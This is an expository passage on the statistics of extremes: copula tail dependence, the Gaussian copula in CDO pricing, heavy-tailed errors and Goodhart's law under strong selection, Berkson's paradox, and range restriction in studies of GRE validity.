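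The table shows, for each of these copulas, the share of the top group on X who are also in the top group on Y. Under each copula, two randomly chosen people have a two-in-three chance of ranking in the same order on X and Y.

| Copula | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Limit (λ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, ρ = 0.5 | 32% | 13% | 5.4% | 0 |
| Student t, ν = 4, ρ = 0.5 | 38% | 29% | 26% | 25% |
| Gumbel, α = 2/3 | 46% | 42% | 41% | 41% |

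The normal and the Student t differ by only six percentage points in the top 10%, but in the top 0.1%, joint extremes are almost five times as common under the Student t.

A λ of zero covers very different cases, from unrelated variables to normal ones with a correlation of 0.99. To distinguish them, Anthony Ledford and Jonathan Tawn introduced a second coefficient, η. The chance of being in the top share t on both variables behaves like t^(1/η) times a factor that changes much more slowly. Unrelated variables have a chance of t², so their η is 1/2. Copulas with a positive λ have an η of 1. *Bivariate tail estimation*, by Draisma, Ferreira and colleagues, shows that normal variables with correlation ρ have an η of (1 + ρ)/2, and that their slower factor is a power of log t.

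Ledford and Tawn (1998), in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes*, applied the same theory to the Y score of the top scorer on X, and to the chance that the same observation has both the highest X and the highest Y. The theory also explains why the Ali-Mikhail-Haq copula is a poor guide to the normal case. The copula has an η of 1/2, the same as for independent variables, while a normal pair with ρ = 0.5 has an η of 3/4.

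When normal variables are highly correlated, the overlap between their extremes nears zero only at very extreme levels. At ρ = 0.9, about 44% of the top 0.1% on X are also in the top 0.1% on Y. That is more than for the Gumbel copula in the table, although λ is 0 for the normal variables and 0.41 for the Gumbel copula. Wadsworth and Tawn (2013) point out in *A new representation for multivariate tail probabilities* that variables can be markedly dependent at every observable level and still be asymptotically independent. For a group of a given size, the overlap at the relevant level matters more than λ.

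### What brings extremes together

Tail dependence can arise when both variables share a random scale. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* (2009) describes this construction for the Student t, which divides two normal variables with correlation ρ by the same random positive number S. A small S magnifies both variables. Very high values of X come mostly from draws with a small S, and in those draws Y is far from average too.

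This happens even at zero correlation (ρ = 0), where λ is still about 0.08 for ν = 4. *Copula-based Specification of vector MEMs* (2016) also notes that uncorrelated Student t variables are not independent. But a shared scale magnifies low values as much as high ones, so at zero correlation an extremely high X is as likely to come with an extremely low Y as with an extremely high one.

In finance, the shared scale is volatility, the typical size of price movements. *Non-linear dependences in finance* (2013) models the returns on two assets as jointly normal when their volatility is constant. When the assets share a volatility that varies at random, their returns can follow a joint Student t distribution instead. Prices generally move further on turbulent days, so the largest movements in different assets tend to fall on the same days.

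A shared shock can also make extremes coincide, but a shared cause is not enough on its own. *Investigating Extreme Dependences* models one variable, such as the return on a share, as a multiple of a common factor, such as the return on the whole market, plus noise particular to that share. If the factor and the noise are both normal, λ is zero, however strongly the share follows the market. An extreme return on the share then usually requires both a large market movement and large noise in the same direction.

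If the factor and the noise both follow Student t distributions with the same ν, an extreme return on the share usually comes from a single huge value of one or the other. λ is then the fraction of these extremes that come from the market. When the market's contribution and the noise have the same scale, λ is one half. When the noise has twice the scale and ν = 4, λ is 1/17, or about 6%, even though the correlation is still 0.45.

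### When the same observation tops both lists

Dombry and colleagues proved a simple result about the concurrence probability for max-stable pairs. Suppose we take the highest X and the highest Y from each of many batches of observations, whether or not the two come from the same observation. The pair is max-stable if these batch maxima have the same copula as the original observations. The Gumbel copula has this property, but the normal copula doesn't because its maxima become independent as the batches grow.

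For a max-stable pair, the concurrence probability tends to Kendall's τ. This is the chance that two random observations come in the same order on both variables minus the chance that they come in opposite orders. In the Gumbel case, τ is 1 − α, so at α = 0.5 the same observation has the highest value on both variables half the time, however large the sample.

In a sample of n, the chance is exactly τ + (1 − τ)/n, which approaches τ as n grows. For n = 2 this equals (1 + τ)/2, the chance that two observations rank in the same order on both variables. At α = 0.5, the chance is 75% for two observations, 55% for ten and 50.05% for a thousand. For the Gumbel copula in the table, τ is 1/3, so the chance drops from 67% in a sample of two to 33.4% in a sample of 1,000.

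The τ in this theorem is Kendall's τ of the maxima, not of the scores themselves. For normal scores with ρ = 0.5, Kendall's τ of the scores is also 1/3, yet the limiting chance is zero. In simulations by Dombry and colleagues, when the data were far from max-stable, Kendall's τ averaged about 0.47 although the true limit was 0.25.

For copulas that are not max-stable, their results still place the limiting chance of a double winner between λ/2 and λ, under mild conditions. With the Student t copula in the table, the same person would top both lists between 13% and 25% of the time, even in an enormous population.

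The same authors applied the theorem to daily temperatures from 424 weather stations across the continental United States between 1911 and 2010. They wanted to know how often a single spell of weather sets the season's extreme at two places. For each pair of stations, they took the coldest temperature of every autumn and winter and the hottest of every spring and summer, and calculated Kendall's τ between the two stations' series. This doesn't require comparing dates, but it assumes that seasonal extremes are close to max-stable.

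The chance was highest for stations near each other, and it stayed high over longer distances for cold extremes than for hot ones. Dombry and colleagues suggest that this is because the high-pressure systems that bring severe cold last longer and cover larger areas.

They then estimated, for each place, the average area over which the same event sets the extreme. Between the earlier and later parts of the record, this area grew by about 30% for winter cold and shrank by about as much for summer heat. The dividing year is 1975 in their text but 1950 on their map, so the timing of the change is unclear. They conjecture that the area shrank in summer because warming mixes the atmosphere more and so makes hot spells more local, but they did not test this.

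### Market crashes and the normal copula

Market crashes are the standard example of extremes that coincide. On the worst day for one bank's shares, other banks' shares often have one of their worst days too. A copula used to model these losses therefore has to capture dependence in the lower tail. *Copula Analysis of Risk* (2025) explains that the Gumbel copula links extreme highs and the Clayton copula links extreme lows. The Student t copula links both.

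Before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, the normal copula was nevertheless the standard tool for pricing collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling bonds or mortgage-backed securities and selling claims on the pool in slices. The lowest slice bears the first losses. The senior slice typically loses money only after about 20% of the pool has defaulted, so its safety depends on the probability of many defaults happening together.

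David Li, who worked on credit risk, published the method in 2000. He had discussed such ideas with Embrechts at a conference a year earlier, according to slides from RiskLab, a research group at ETH Zurich. In the usual version, each company's value is the sum of a market factor and a factor of its own, both normal, and the company defaults if its value falls below a threshold. This is the shared-shock model with normal factors, so λ is zero. By the end of 2004, all three main rating agencies were using the method.

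Salmon (2009), in the *Wired* article *Recipe for Disaster*, blamed Li's formula for much of the collapse and said its users had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Donnelly and Embrechts agreed that the formula was too simple and understated how defaults cluster, but called the accusation unjustified. Specialists had published work on its flaws well before the crisis. Lenders who sold their mortgages on had little reason to check the borrowers, and rating agencies advised on the design of products they then rated.

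MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, drew on 114 interviews to trace the formula's role and found that the specialists who used it knew it had flaws. Of the five who gave an opinion before the crisis, four criticized the model, and the fifth acknowledged that it had too few extreme events. They kept using it because everyone else did and because accountants would accept its prices when calculating profits and bonuses.

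MacKenzie and Spears also found that the investment banks' trades in corporate debt, where these specialists worked, lost a lot of money but not enough to bring down a bank. The ruinous losses came from CDOs built from mortgage securities, including $34 billion at Citigroup and $33 billion at the insurer AIG. The rating agencies had assessed these CDOs with normal-copula models. In 2001, with little data to support it, Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between securities backed by the same kind of mortgage, the figure it already used for companies in the same industry.

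This history is weaker evidence against the normal copula than it seems, because too low a correlation has much the same effect as the wrong copula. Suppose two securities each have a 1% chance of default. Under a normal copula with a correlation of 0.3, the second defaults in 5.6% of the cases where the first does. Switching to a Student t copula with ν = 4 raises this to 19%, but so does raising the correlation to 0.6 in the normal copula. The agencies could have made the senior slices look much riskier by using the normal copula with a higher correlation.

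The prices of the slices are better evidence. If the normal copula were right, one correlation would fit every slice of a pool. Traders always needed a higher correlation for the safest slice than for the middle ones, so prices implied more joint disasters than the model allowed. These prices still don't measure λ cleanly, since one of MacKenzie and Spears's interviewees thought that buyers wouldn't bother with a slice that paid as little as the model implied. During the crisis, the safest slices at times became so cheap that no correlation could reproduce their prices.

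### Why λ is hard to estimate

The obvious way to estimate λ is to choose a cutoff, calculate what share of the top group on X is also in the top group on Y, and see whether that share levels off as the cutoff rises. De Carvalho and Ramos describe a version that uses 2 − log C(q, q)/log q, which also tends to λ as q approaches 1.

The copulas are hard to tell apart from data because they differ most where there are the fewest observations. In a sample of 1,000, the top 10% on X contains 100 people. With the copulas in the table, about 32 of them would also be in the top 10% on Y under the normal and 38 under the Student t, a gap that chance could easily produce. The top 1% contains only ten people, and the expected counts are 1.3 and 2.9. A sample of 100,000 would be large enough to distinguish the copulas, because the top 0.1% would contain 100 people and the expected counts would be 5 and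 26. Only one or two of the 147 workers in the strength data are in the top 1%, too few to tell whether λ is zero for grip and arm strength.

A small λ is even harder to detect. *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences* treats values up to 5% as indistinguishable from zero. A Student t copula with ν = 20 and ρ = 0.5 has a λ of about 1.5%, so for most purposes it can be treated as a normal copula.

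Draisma and colleagues instead estimate η and test whether it equals 1. They score each observation by the worse of its two ranks, so only observations high on both variables score well, and then measure how quickly the number of observations falls as the score rises. When λ is zero, the standard error of one of their estimators is about η/√m, where m is the number of top observations used. For normal variables with ρ = 0.9, η is 0.95. Distinguishing that from 1 would take a margin of error below 0.05, which requires about 1,400 observations from the joint tail alone. The slow logarithmic factor can also bias the estimate, and a larger sample reduces that bias only gradually.

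A share that looks stable doesn't prove that λ is positive either. *Tails of correlation mixtures of elliptical copulas* considers pairs whose correlation varies at random, as it might between calm and turbulent markets. At the cutoffs available in real data, the extremes of such pairs can coincide much more often than they do in the limit. In most samples, the case for a positive λ therefore has to include a known mechanism for joint extremes, such as a storm that covers both weather stations or a panic that hits every bank.

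## How the shape of the tails changes the result

When a recruiter uses test scores to find able workers, the score is a proxy and ability is the goal. We can write the proxy as

U = V + X

where V is the goal and X now stands for the error. Every proxy fits this equation, because the error is simply the difference between the proxy and the goal. The real assumption, which most of the theory needs, is that V and X are independent, so that good and bad candidates have the same chance of any given error. How much of a very high U then comes from V depends on the tails of the two parts.

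### One large value or two moderate ones

If V and X are both normal, the goal makes up a fixed share of the total on average, equal to Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)). This share is ρ², where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. The formula for regression to the mean has ρ instead because it measures each score in its own SDs, while here both are in the same units. Suppose V and X each have a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the total is 10. The goal then averages 5 with an SD of 0.71, so a total of 10 nearly always consists of two values near 5.

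If the two variables are instead exponential, each with a mean of 1, the chance that a given one exceeds x is e^(−x), which shrinks by the same factor each time x increases by 1. When the total is 10, the goal still averages half of it, but every split is equally likely, because the probability density of a split into v and 10 − v is e^(−v) × e^(−(10 − v)), which equals e^(−10) whatever v is.

With heavier tails, as in the earlier model of a share and its market, a large total usually comes almost entirely from one of the two variables. Suppose that each variable exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The total can exceed 100 because one variable exceeds 100, which has a chance of about 2 in a million, or because both exceed 50, which has a chance of about 1 in 16 billion. For the two normal variables and a total of 10, both exceeding 5 is about 5 billion times as likely as one exceeding 10. In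 the heavy-tailed case, the goal still averages half of the total, but only because it supplies nearly all of it half the time and almost none of it otherwise.

The exponential distribution marks the boundary between these two patterns. Nair, Wierman and Zwart, in *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, define a distribution as heavy-tailed if its tail is heavier than that of every exponential. They call the dominance of one large value the "catastrophe principle". It is also commonly called the principle of a single big jump, as in the subtitle of Wierman's lecture *An Introduction to Heavy Tails for ML Researchers*, and *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance* (2022) calls it black swan dominance. The principle requires a slightly stronger property than a heavy tail: the variable must be subexponential. This means that the sum of two independent copies is, in the limit, twice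 as likely as a single copy to exceed a high level. Power laws and the log-normal distribution both qualify.

*Too Much Good News is Bad News* (Cunningham, 2024) illustrates the difference with groups of people. If a random group has a high average height, its members are probably all tall. If it has a high average number of Twitter followers, it probably contains one celebrity. Cunningham uses this to dispute Scott Sumner's claim that extreme events generally have several causes. Bob Beamon's record long jump of 1968 was so much longer than other jumps that Cunningham attributes it to one big cause, though a single jump is little evidence about the shape of a tail.

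### When one tail is heavier than the other

If the goal and the error have different tails, the one with the heavier tail supplies most of a very large total. This happens even when both are exponential. If the goal has a mean of 1 and the error a mean of 2, the expected goal levels off at 2 as the total grows. If we swap the means, the expected error levels off at 2 and the goal supplies the rest.

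When the error is heavy-tailed and the goal is light-tailed, the expected goal rises with the proxy at first, then falls back towards its overall mean, because a very high proxy is much more likely to come from a huge error than from a high goal. For example, if the goal is normal with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and the error follows a Student t distribution with ν = 3, the expected goal is about 0.2 when the proxy (goal plus error) is 20, and only 0.04 when it is 100.

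Cunningham gives the example of an online experiment with a margin of error of one percentage point. A measured improvement of 2% is persuasive, but one of 50% suggests that someone set up the experiment wrongly. Cunningham traces this reasoning to a 1961 paper by de Finetti on when to reject outliers, and adds a test for cases where the goal is normally distributed. In those cases, the expected goal falls as the proxy rises wherever the logarithm of the proxy's density curves upwards, so one can find these ranges from the distribution of proxy scores alone.

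When the goal has heavy tails and the error has light tails, the top scorers do coincide. A commenter on *Why the tails come apart* drew 1,000 values of a factor from the Cauchy distribution and added normal noise with an SD of 1 to get the outcome. The Cauchy's tails are so heavy that its mean and variance are undefined, and so is the factor's correlation with the outcome. Half of the factor's values lie between −1 and 1, where the noise easily changes their order. But the largest of 1,000 values is typically in the hundreds, and the second largest is usually far below it. The same observation therefore has the highest factor and the highest outcome about 99.6% of the time, and this chance rises towards 100% as the sample grows.

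The commenter's explanation was that each new extreme value of the factor lands well beyond the earlier ones, whereas new values from a normal distribution mostly fall close to existing ones. Lewis ran the code and agreed that the noise was tiny compared with the spread of the factor, so the plot was almost a straight line.

### The theorem for independent errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, give exact conditions under which the goal falls all the way back to its average, a result that two of them first proved in 2023. The name refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Most of the paper is about penalties on KL divergence in AI training, but this theorem concerns plain selection. We keep only the candidates whose proxy is at least t, and then raise t without limit. If V and X are independent,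 the expected goal of those who pass tends to E[V], the average without any selection, provided that:

- V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential;
- t^p · P(V > t)/P(X > t) tends to 0 for some p greater than 1.

The proof weights each possible goal v by the chance that the error makes up the rest, P(X > t − v), and splits the values of v into four ranges. Over the range of ordinary goals, a heavy tail is so flat that an error is hardly more likely to exceed t − v than t. These candidates all have about the same chance of passing, so the goal keeps its usual distribution. Very low goals are too rare to affect the average. Goals that are large but well short of t also need a large error, and one large value is much more likely than two. Goals near t or above it need little or no error to pass. Each adds at least about t to the sum behind the average, so they have to be rarer than errors of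 that size by more than a factor of t, which is why p must be greater than 1.

To see why the last condition matters, suppose that P(V > t) falls as t^(−3.5) and P(X > t) as t^(−3). The error has the heavier tail and produces nearly all of the highest scores. But roughly one in √t of the scores near t comes from a goal of about t, so the expected goal still grows roughly as √t.

In the other direction, Kwa and colleagues prove that if P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) tends to 0, as it does for normal errors, then the expected goal grows without limit for any independent goal that has a finite mean and no upper bound. To reach the same threshold, a candidate with a goal below some level c needs an error at least one unit larger than a candidate with a goal above c + 1 does, and at a high threshold that extra unit becomes very unlikely. This holds even if the goal's tail is much lighter than the error's.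 Exponential errors don't meet the condition because the ratio stays constant, which is why the goal could level off in the example with two exponentials.

"Catastrophic" is a strong word for the heavy-tailed result, in which selection ends up no better than choosing at random. With an independent error, selection never does worse than random, because whatever the error X is, requiring V to be at least t − X can only raise the expected V.

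### Useless and harmful selection

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) classifies cases by the correlation between proxy and goal among selected candidates. Under its weak law, this correlation drops to about zero and further optimization is useless, while under its strong law the correlation becomes negative and further optimization is harmful. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes these as stages that selection passes through as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

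The table compares three error distributions. The goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each error has an SD of 0.087, so the correlation between proxy and goal across all candidates is 0.96 in every column. The power-law error exceeds x with probability (0.1/x)³, for x above 0.1. Each entry is the expected goal of the candidates who pass.

| Share of candidates kept | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
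|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| Top 0.01% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.61 |
| Top 0.0001% | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.52 |

Selecting the top 10% produces nearly the same gain with all three types of error. As selection becomes stricter, the gain still grows slightly with normal error, stops growing with exponential error, and almost disappears with power-law error.

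The exponential column is an example of the weak law. When an exponential error exceeds a threshold, the average excess is the same however high the threshold is. Once the threshold is above 1, every candidate needs a positive error to pass, and raising the threshold further removes the same fraction of good and bad candidates.

Under the power law, errors overshoot higher thresholds by more on average, which makes the correlation negative. At a proxy threshold of 2, a candidate with a goal of 0 needs an error of at least 2, while one with a goal of 1 needs an error of at least 1. Errors that exceed a threshold average 1.5 times that threshold. Successful candidates with a goal of 0 therefore have an average proxy score of 3, while those with a goal of 1 average 2.5.

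Deciding when to stop requires some knowledge of the tails as well as the correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a rule of thumb based on the correlation alone, in which the share of candidates kept should be no smaller than about √(1/ρ² − 1). That is roughly half at ρ = 0.9 and 14% at ρ = 0.99. For the errors in the table, the rule would mean stopping at the top 30%. This is too cautious even for the power-law error, where the expected goal peaks at about the top 8%, and for the normal error there is no reason to stop at all.

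They also state that if goal and error both follow power laws, the correlation turns negative whenever the error has the heavier tail. But their formula doesn't support this when the tails are close. It gives a positive correlation in the example where the expected goal grew as √t. In their numerical calculations for log-normal errors, the goal appeared to rise, fall and then rise again, though they warn that the numbers may be unreliable. A second rise could not last, because a log-normal error and a bounded goal satisfy the theorem's conditions, so the goal must eventually return to its average.

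### When the error depends on the goal

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this theory. If weak candidates are more likely to cheat on a test, for example, people with low ability will have the largest errors. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors seem to violate the assumption. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and work out two cases.

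In one of them, goal and error are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. At a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

m · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

With a = 1 and b = 0.25, the goal makes up 80% of the proxy score if the goal and the error are independent. A covariance of 0.25 between them lowers this to 71%, and a covariance of −0.25 raises it to 100%. A negative covariance helps because candidates with a high goal value then tend to have a negative error, so they need an even higher goal value to reach the threshold. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the result for goals with a larger variance than the error. Since a + c is the covariance between proxy and goal, selection lowers the goal only if the two were negatively correlated to begin with.

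This case is called the benign law because, as selection gets stricter, the correlation among those selected tends to zero while the expected value of the goal keeps rising. With an overall correlation of 0.9, the correlation is 0.54 among the top 1% and 0.36 among the top one in a million, yet the expected value of the goal rises from 2.4 to 4.5 SD. Range restriction lowers the correlation, so a correlation near zero does not show that further selection is useless.

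The two papers also define "weak" and "strong" differently. In the newer paper, Majka and El-Mhamdi call the law weak if the expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum, and strong only if the goal falls to its minimum. The power-law column of the table is weak by their definition, because the goal falls only to its average, but strong by the older one.

Their other case is strong by either definition. The goal is exponential with a mean of 1, and the error depends on it through

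P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)), for x above η

Here η is the smallest possible error, and b, which no longer stands for a variance, controls how fast the tail falls off. Across all candidates, the error follows a power law and exceeds x with probability (η/x)^(b−1). But an error much larger than η is likely only if v is close to zero, so candidates with very large errors have almost none of the goal. At a high threshold m, the expected value of the goal is about (η/m)^(b−1). With η = 1, b = 4 and a threshold of 100, this is about one millionth, while the average without selection is 1. This happens even though the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.65 across all candidates.

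Lighter error tails make this case worse, which is the reverse of the pattern for independent errors. A larger b means a lighter tail, and raising b from 3 to 4 lowers the expected goal at a threshold of 100 from one ten-thousandth to one millionth. This happens because, with a lighter tail, the goal must be even closer to zero to produce an error of the same size. The way goal and error are coupled can therefore matter as much as how heavy the tails are.

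Light tails don't guarantee a good selection either. Kwa and colleagues describe a normal goal with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1, and a normal error with a mean of 0 and an SD of 2 that affects only candidates whose goal is between −1 and 1. If the error affected everyone, the expected goal would be a fifth of the total score and would grow without limit as the score rose. Because candidates outside that range are measured perfectly, the highest scores instead come almost entirely from candidates within it who have large errors. The paper gives the limit of the expected goal as 0, but it is 1, because candidates at the top of the range need the smallest errors to reach a given score. The selection is still worse than if the error affected everyone, even though the proxy is more accurate for the best candidates.

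El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the expected goal falls towards minus infinity as selection gets stricter. The error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier where the goal is lower, and strict selection favours candidates with the heaviest error tail. Checking that a proxy is unbiased and equally precise for all kinds of candidates would not reveal the problem.

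El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a case in which such a dependence arises by itself. A system recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates this drift. Among 100,000 candidate algorithms, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The algorithm with the best proxy score, about 61,000, scored only 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score of any candidate was about 56,500. They call the example suggestive rather than compelling, since they chose the user's behaviour and the size of the mistake themselves.

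## Why correlations shrink or reverse among selected elites

An employer can compare test scores with job performance only for the people it hired, and a university can follow only the students it admitted. In groups like these, two variables that are positively correlated in the whole population are often only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively correlated. The result depends on whether the selectors used one of the variables or both.

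### Selection on one variable

If people get in on X alone, the line that predicts Y from X keeps its slope and the scatter around it stays the same, as with grip and arm strength. Only the spread of X changes. Let u be the SD of X in the selected group divided by its SD in the whole population. The covariance of X and Y then falls from ρ to ρu², and the variance of Y falls from 1 to 1 − ρ² + ρ²u². Dividing the covariance by the two SDs gives the new correlation:

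ρ' = ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For the top 10% of a normal variable, u is 0.41, so a correlation of 0.5 falls to 0.23. For the top 1%, u is 0.31 and the correlation falls to 0.18. The correlation stays positive however strict the cutoff is, and an extra point of X still adds half a point of Y on average. Among the half of the 147 workers with the stronger grip, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.44 between grip and arm strength, close to the 0.47 in the data.

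### Selection on a sum

Many selectors add two measures together, as when a university admits applicants based on the sum of their test scores and grades. An applicant with a modest test score then needs excellent grades to get in, and vice versa. Among admitted students, those with higher test scores therefore tend to have lower grades.

The variances of the sum and the difference show how strong this effect is. With both variables in SDs, X + Y has a variance of 2(1 + ρ) and X − Y has a variance of 2(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.5 these are 3 and 1, so the ellipse is longer along the rising diagonal than across it. Under the bivariate normal, the sum and the difference are independent, so selecting on the sum leaves the difference alone. Keeping the top 10% cuts the variance of the sum from 3 to 0.51, while that of the difference remains 1. The cloud is now wider across the diagonal than along it,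 so it slopes downwards. Its correlation is the variance of the sum minus that of the difference, divided by their total:

(0.51 − 1) / (0.51 + 1) = −0.33

| Share kept (ρ = 0.5 overall) | Correlation after selection on X | Correlation after selection on X + Y |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Top 10% | 0.23 | −0.33 |
| Top 1% | 0.18 | −0.55 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.15 | −0.66 |

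When selectors keep the people with the highest sum of X and Y, the correlation among those kept depends on ρ, the correlation in the whole population, and on how many people they keep. At ρ = 0.5, it turns negative once they keep less than about 44% of the population. At ρ = 0.9, it turns negative only when they keep fewer than about 1 person in 9,000. If X and Y are unrelated in the whole population, any cutoff on the sum makes the correlation negative. The slope changes too. At ρ = 0.5, among the top 10% on the sum, an extra point of X goes with a third of a point less of Y on average.

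This reversal is called Berkson's paradox, after the statistician Joseph Berkson. It is a form of collider bias, the distortion that comes from selecting on, or adjusting for, a common outcome of two variables or of their causes (Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn, 2016, *The Magnitude and Direction of Collider Bias for Binary Variables*). The common outcome is called the collider. In the university example, the collider is admission, which depends on both test scores and grades.

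### The top scorers differ without any selection

Neither kind of selection explains why different people come first on X and Y. In an unfiltered group of 1,000 with ρ = 0.5, the same person tops both lists only 4.4% of the time.

If we keep only the 100 people with the highest X scores, the correlation drops to 0.23, but the chance that the same person comes first on both X and Y rises from about 4.4% to about 6%. This is because the top scorer on X is always kept, while some people who could beat them on Y are excluded. If we instead keep the 100 people with the highest totals, the correlation falls to −0.33, but the chance of one person coming first on both stays at about 4.4%, because the top scorers on X and Y are both kept about 99% of the time.

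A low correlation within an elite is therefore a poor measure of how often the top scorers on one variable are also the top scorers on the other. This matters for research on whether junior champions become adult champions and on intelligence within the top 1%, because the people in these studies have already been strictly selected.

### Hospital patients

Berkson (1946), in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, warned against looking for links between diseases in hospital records. In one of Berkson's hypothetical examples, which Nguyen and colleagues reproduce, 3% of a population of 10 million have cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gallbladder. The rate is the same for people with and without diabetes, so the two diseases are unrelated. But among hospital patients, 4.9% of those with diabetes have cholecystitis, compared with 3.3% of those without.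 The odds ratio among these patients is 1.5, whereas it would be 1 if the diseases were unrelated.

In Berkson's hospital example, selection creates a positive association between diabetes and cholecystitis, whereas selecting on a sum lowered the correlation. Nguyen and colleagues give a rule that covers both cases when each variable is a yes-or-no condition. If having both conditions multiplies the chance of admission by the product of their separate effects, selection creates no association. The association is positive if the joint effect is larger than that product and negative if it is smaller. Diabetes alone multiplies the chance of admission by about 1.4 and cholecystitis alone by about 1.1, for a product of about 1.5. Having both multiplies it by 2.3, so the association among patients is positive.

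When either of two causes is enough by itself to produce an effect, the causes are negatively associated among people who show that effect. Nguyen and colleagues describe a party of 100 guests, half of whom ate tainted sandwiches. Five guests in each half have flu, and both flu and the sandwiches cause fever. Among guests with a fever, only 10% of those who ate the sandwiches have flu, but all of those who didn't eat them do.

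For three decades, researchers cited Berkson's argument without demonstrating the effect in real patients. *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979) reported a test using household interviews with 2,784 people from the general population, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. Respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints were almost unrelated in the whole sample, with an odds ratio of 1.06, but the odds ratio was 4.06 among the recent patients. Five of the 17 people with both conditions had been in hospital, compared with about 1 in 11 of everyone else.

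For another pair, fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio fell from 1.89 in the whole sample to 0.37 among the patients. This apparent reversal is weak evidence because only one patient had both conditions, and one more such patient would have roughly doubled the ratio.

The problem persists in research on electronic health records. *Leveraging electronic health record data to evidence collider stratification bias* examined whether diabetes is linked to tears of the rotator cuff, a group of muscles and tendons in the shoulder. When the researchers limited the controls to people who had undergone imaging, type 1 diabetes was much more common among the controls than in the general population, so diabetes appeared to go with fewer tears. The same requirement did not distort the results for body mass index, which shows that a selection rule does not necessarily bias every comparison.

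### Graduate admissions

American universities have long used the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardized test, to choose graduate students. In a 1975 article in *Science*, the psychologist Robyn Dawes discussed how poorly the usual admission criteria seem to predict success. The blog post *GRE utility for graduate school and conditioning on the dependent variable*, which quotes the article, notes that at many universities the GRE scores and grade averages of admitted students have a weak negative association. We would expect this if committees let a strength in one make up for a weakness in the other.

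The same trade-off makes the test look less useful than it is. If test scores, grades and later success all correlate at 0.5 with one another among applicants, and the university admits the top 10% on test scores plus grades, the correlation between test scores and success among the admitted students is only 0.16. It would be 0.23 if the university selected on the test alone. Admitted students with lower test scores tend to have better grades, which also contribute to success, so they do nearly as well as the others.

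A test unrelated to both grades and success would look even worse. If the committee still gave it equal weight, its correlation with success among admitted students would be −0.29, because students who got in on their test scores would have weaker grades. A correlation near zero among admitted students can therefore indicate that the test predicts success, provided the committee gave it substantial weight.

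In *Range restriction, admissions criteria, and correlation studies of standardized tests*, Small (2017) used computer simulations to answer the related criticism that many successful scientists had low GRE scores. The simulations produced such scientists whenever performance depended on several variables. Their existence therefore doesn't show that the test is irrelevant, just as two lists can be related even when different people top them.

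The most direct evidence comes from *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range*, which studied a doctoral programme in psychology that admitted students without regard to their GRE scores. The standard deviation of scores was essentially the same among its 204 applicants and 138 enrolled students. Among the enrolled students, total GRE scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.70 with the measures of performance, considerably higher than most studies report. The study covered a single department, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but selection on the GRE cannot have lowered them.

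### When a correction is justified

The formula for selection on X can also run backwards. If r is the correlation in the selected group and U is 1/u, the correlation in the whole pool is

ρ = rU / √(1 − r² + r²U²)

Thorndike's Case II correction recovers the original correlation of 0.5 from an observed correlation of 0.23 and a u of 0.41. It assumes that the selectors used X alone, and that the line stays straight, with the same scatter around it, over the unobserved part of the range. For an employer that hired the top 10%, this means extrapolating to the 90% it turned away. The correction also requires an accurate value of u for that applicant pool. An employer doesn't need the correction if it only wants to know how well the test distinguishes among its current staff.

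The formula can be badly wrong when selection also depended on something other than the test score. In the admissions example, the SD of test scores among admitted students is 61% of the SD among applicants. Using that ratio to correct the observed correlation of 0.16 gives 0.26, but the true correlation is 0.5. Le and Schmidt (2006) cite a real example in which treating indirect selection as direct led to serious underestimates for the General Aptitude Test Battery, a set of ability tests. We can correct for indirect selection if we know how the actual basis for selection correlates with both the test and performance. With a newer method, we need to know only u, but we must assume that selection affected performance only through the ability that the test measures.

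Acceptance rates are a poor substitute for u. According to *How selective are psychology graduate programs?*, psychology PhD programmes accepted an average of 11% of applicants. If they had selected on the GRE alone, u would be about 0.42. If they had weighted the GRE and grades equally, and the two correlated at 0.5, u would be about 0.62 and the simple formula would no longer apply.

Estimates can also differ for reasons other than selection. The Educational Testing Service, which produces the GRE, published correlations between GRE scores and graduate grades that averaged about 0.35, twice what independent researchers had found. *Predictive validities* (2009) attributes the gap to a statistical method that inflates estimates, especially when the true correlation is near zero. It also criticizes adjusting correlations upward to correct for range restriction.

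An analyst with the raw data can avoid the correction by using the regression slope. Oh, Mendoza and Le (2023) point out in *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* that direct selection on the test leaves this slope unbiased. The slope gives the expected gain in performance for each extra point on the test, which is often what an employer needs to know.

### The dispute over hiring tests

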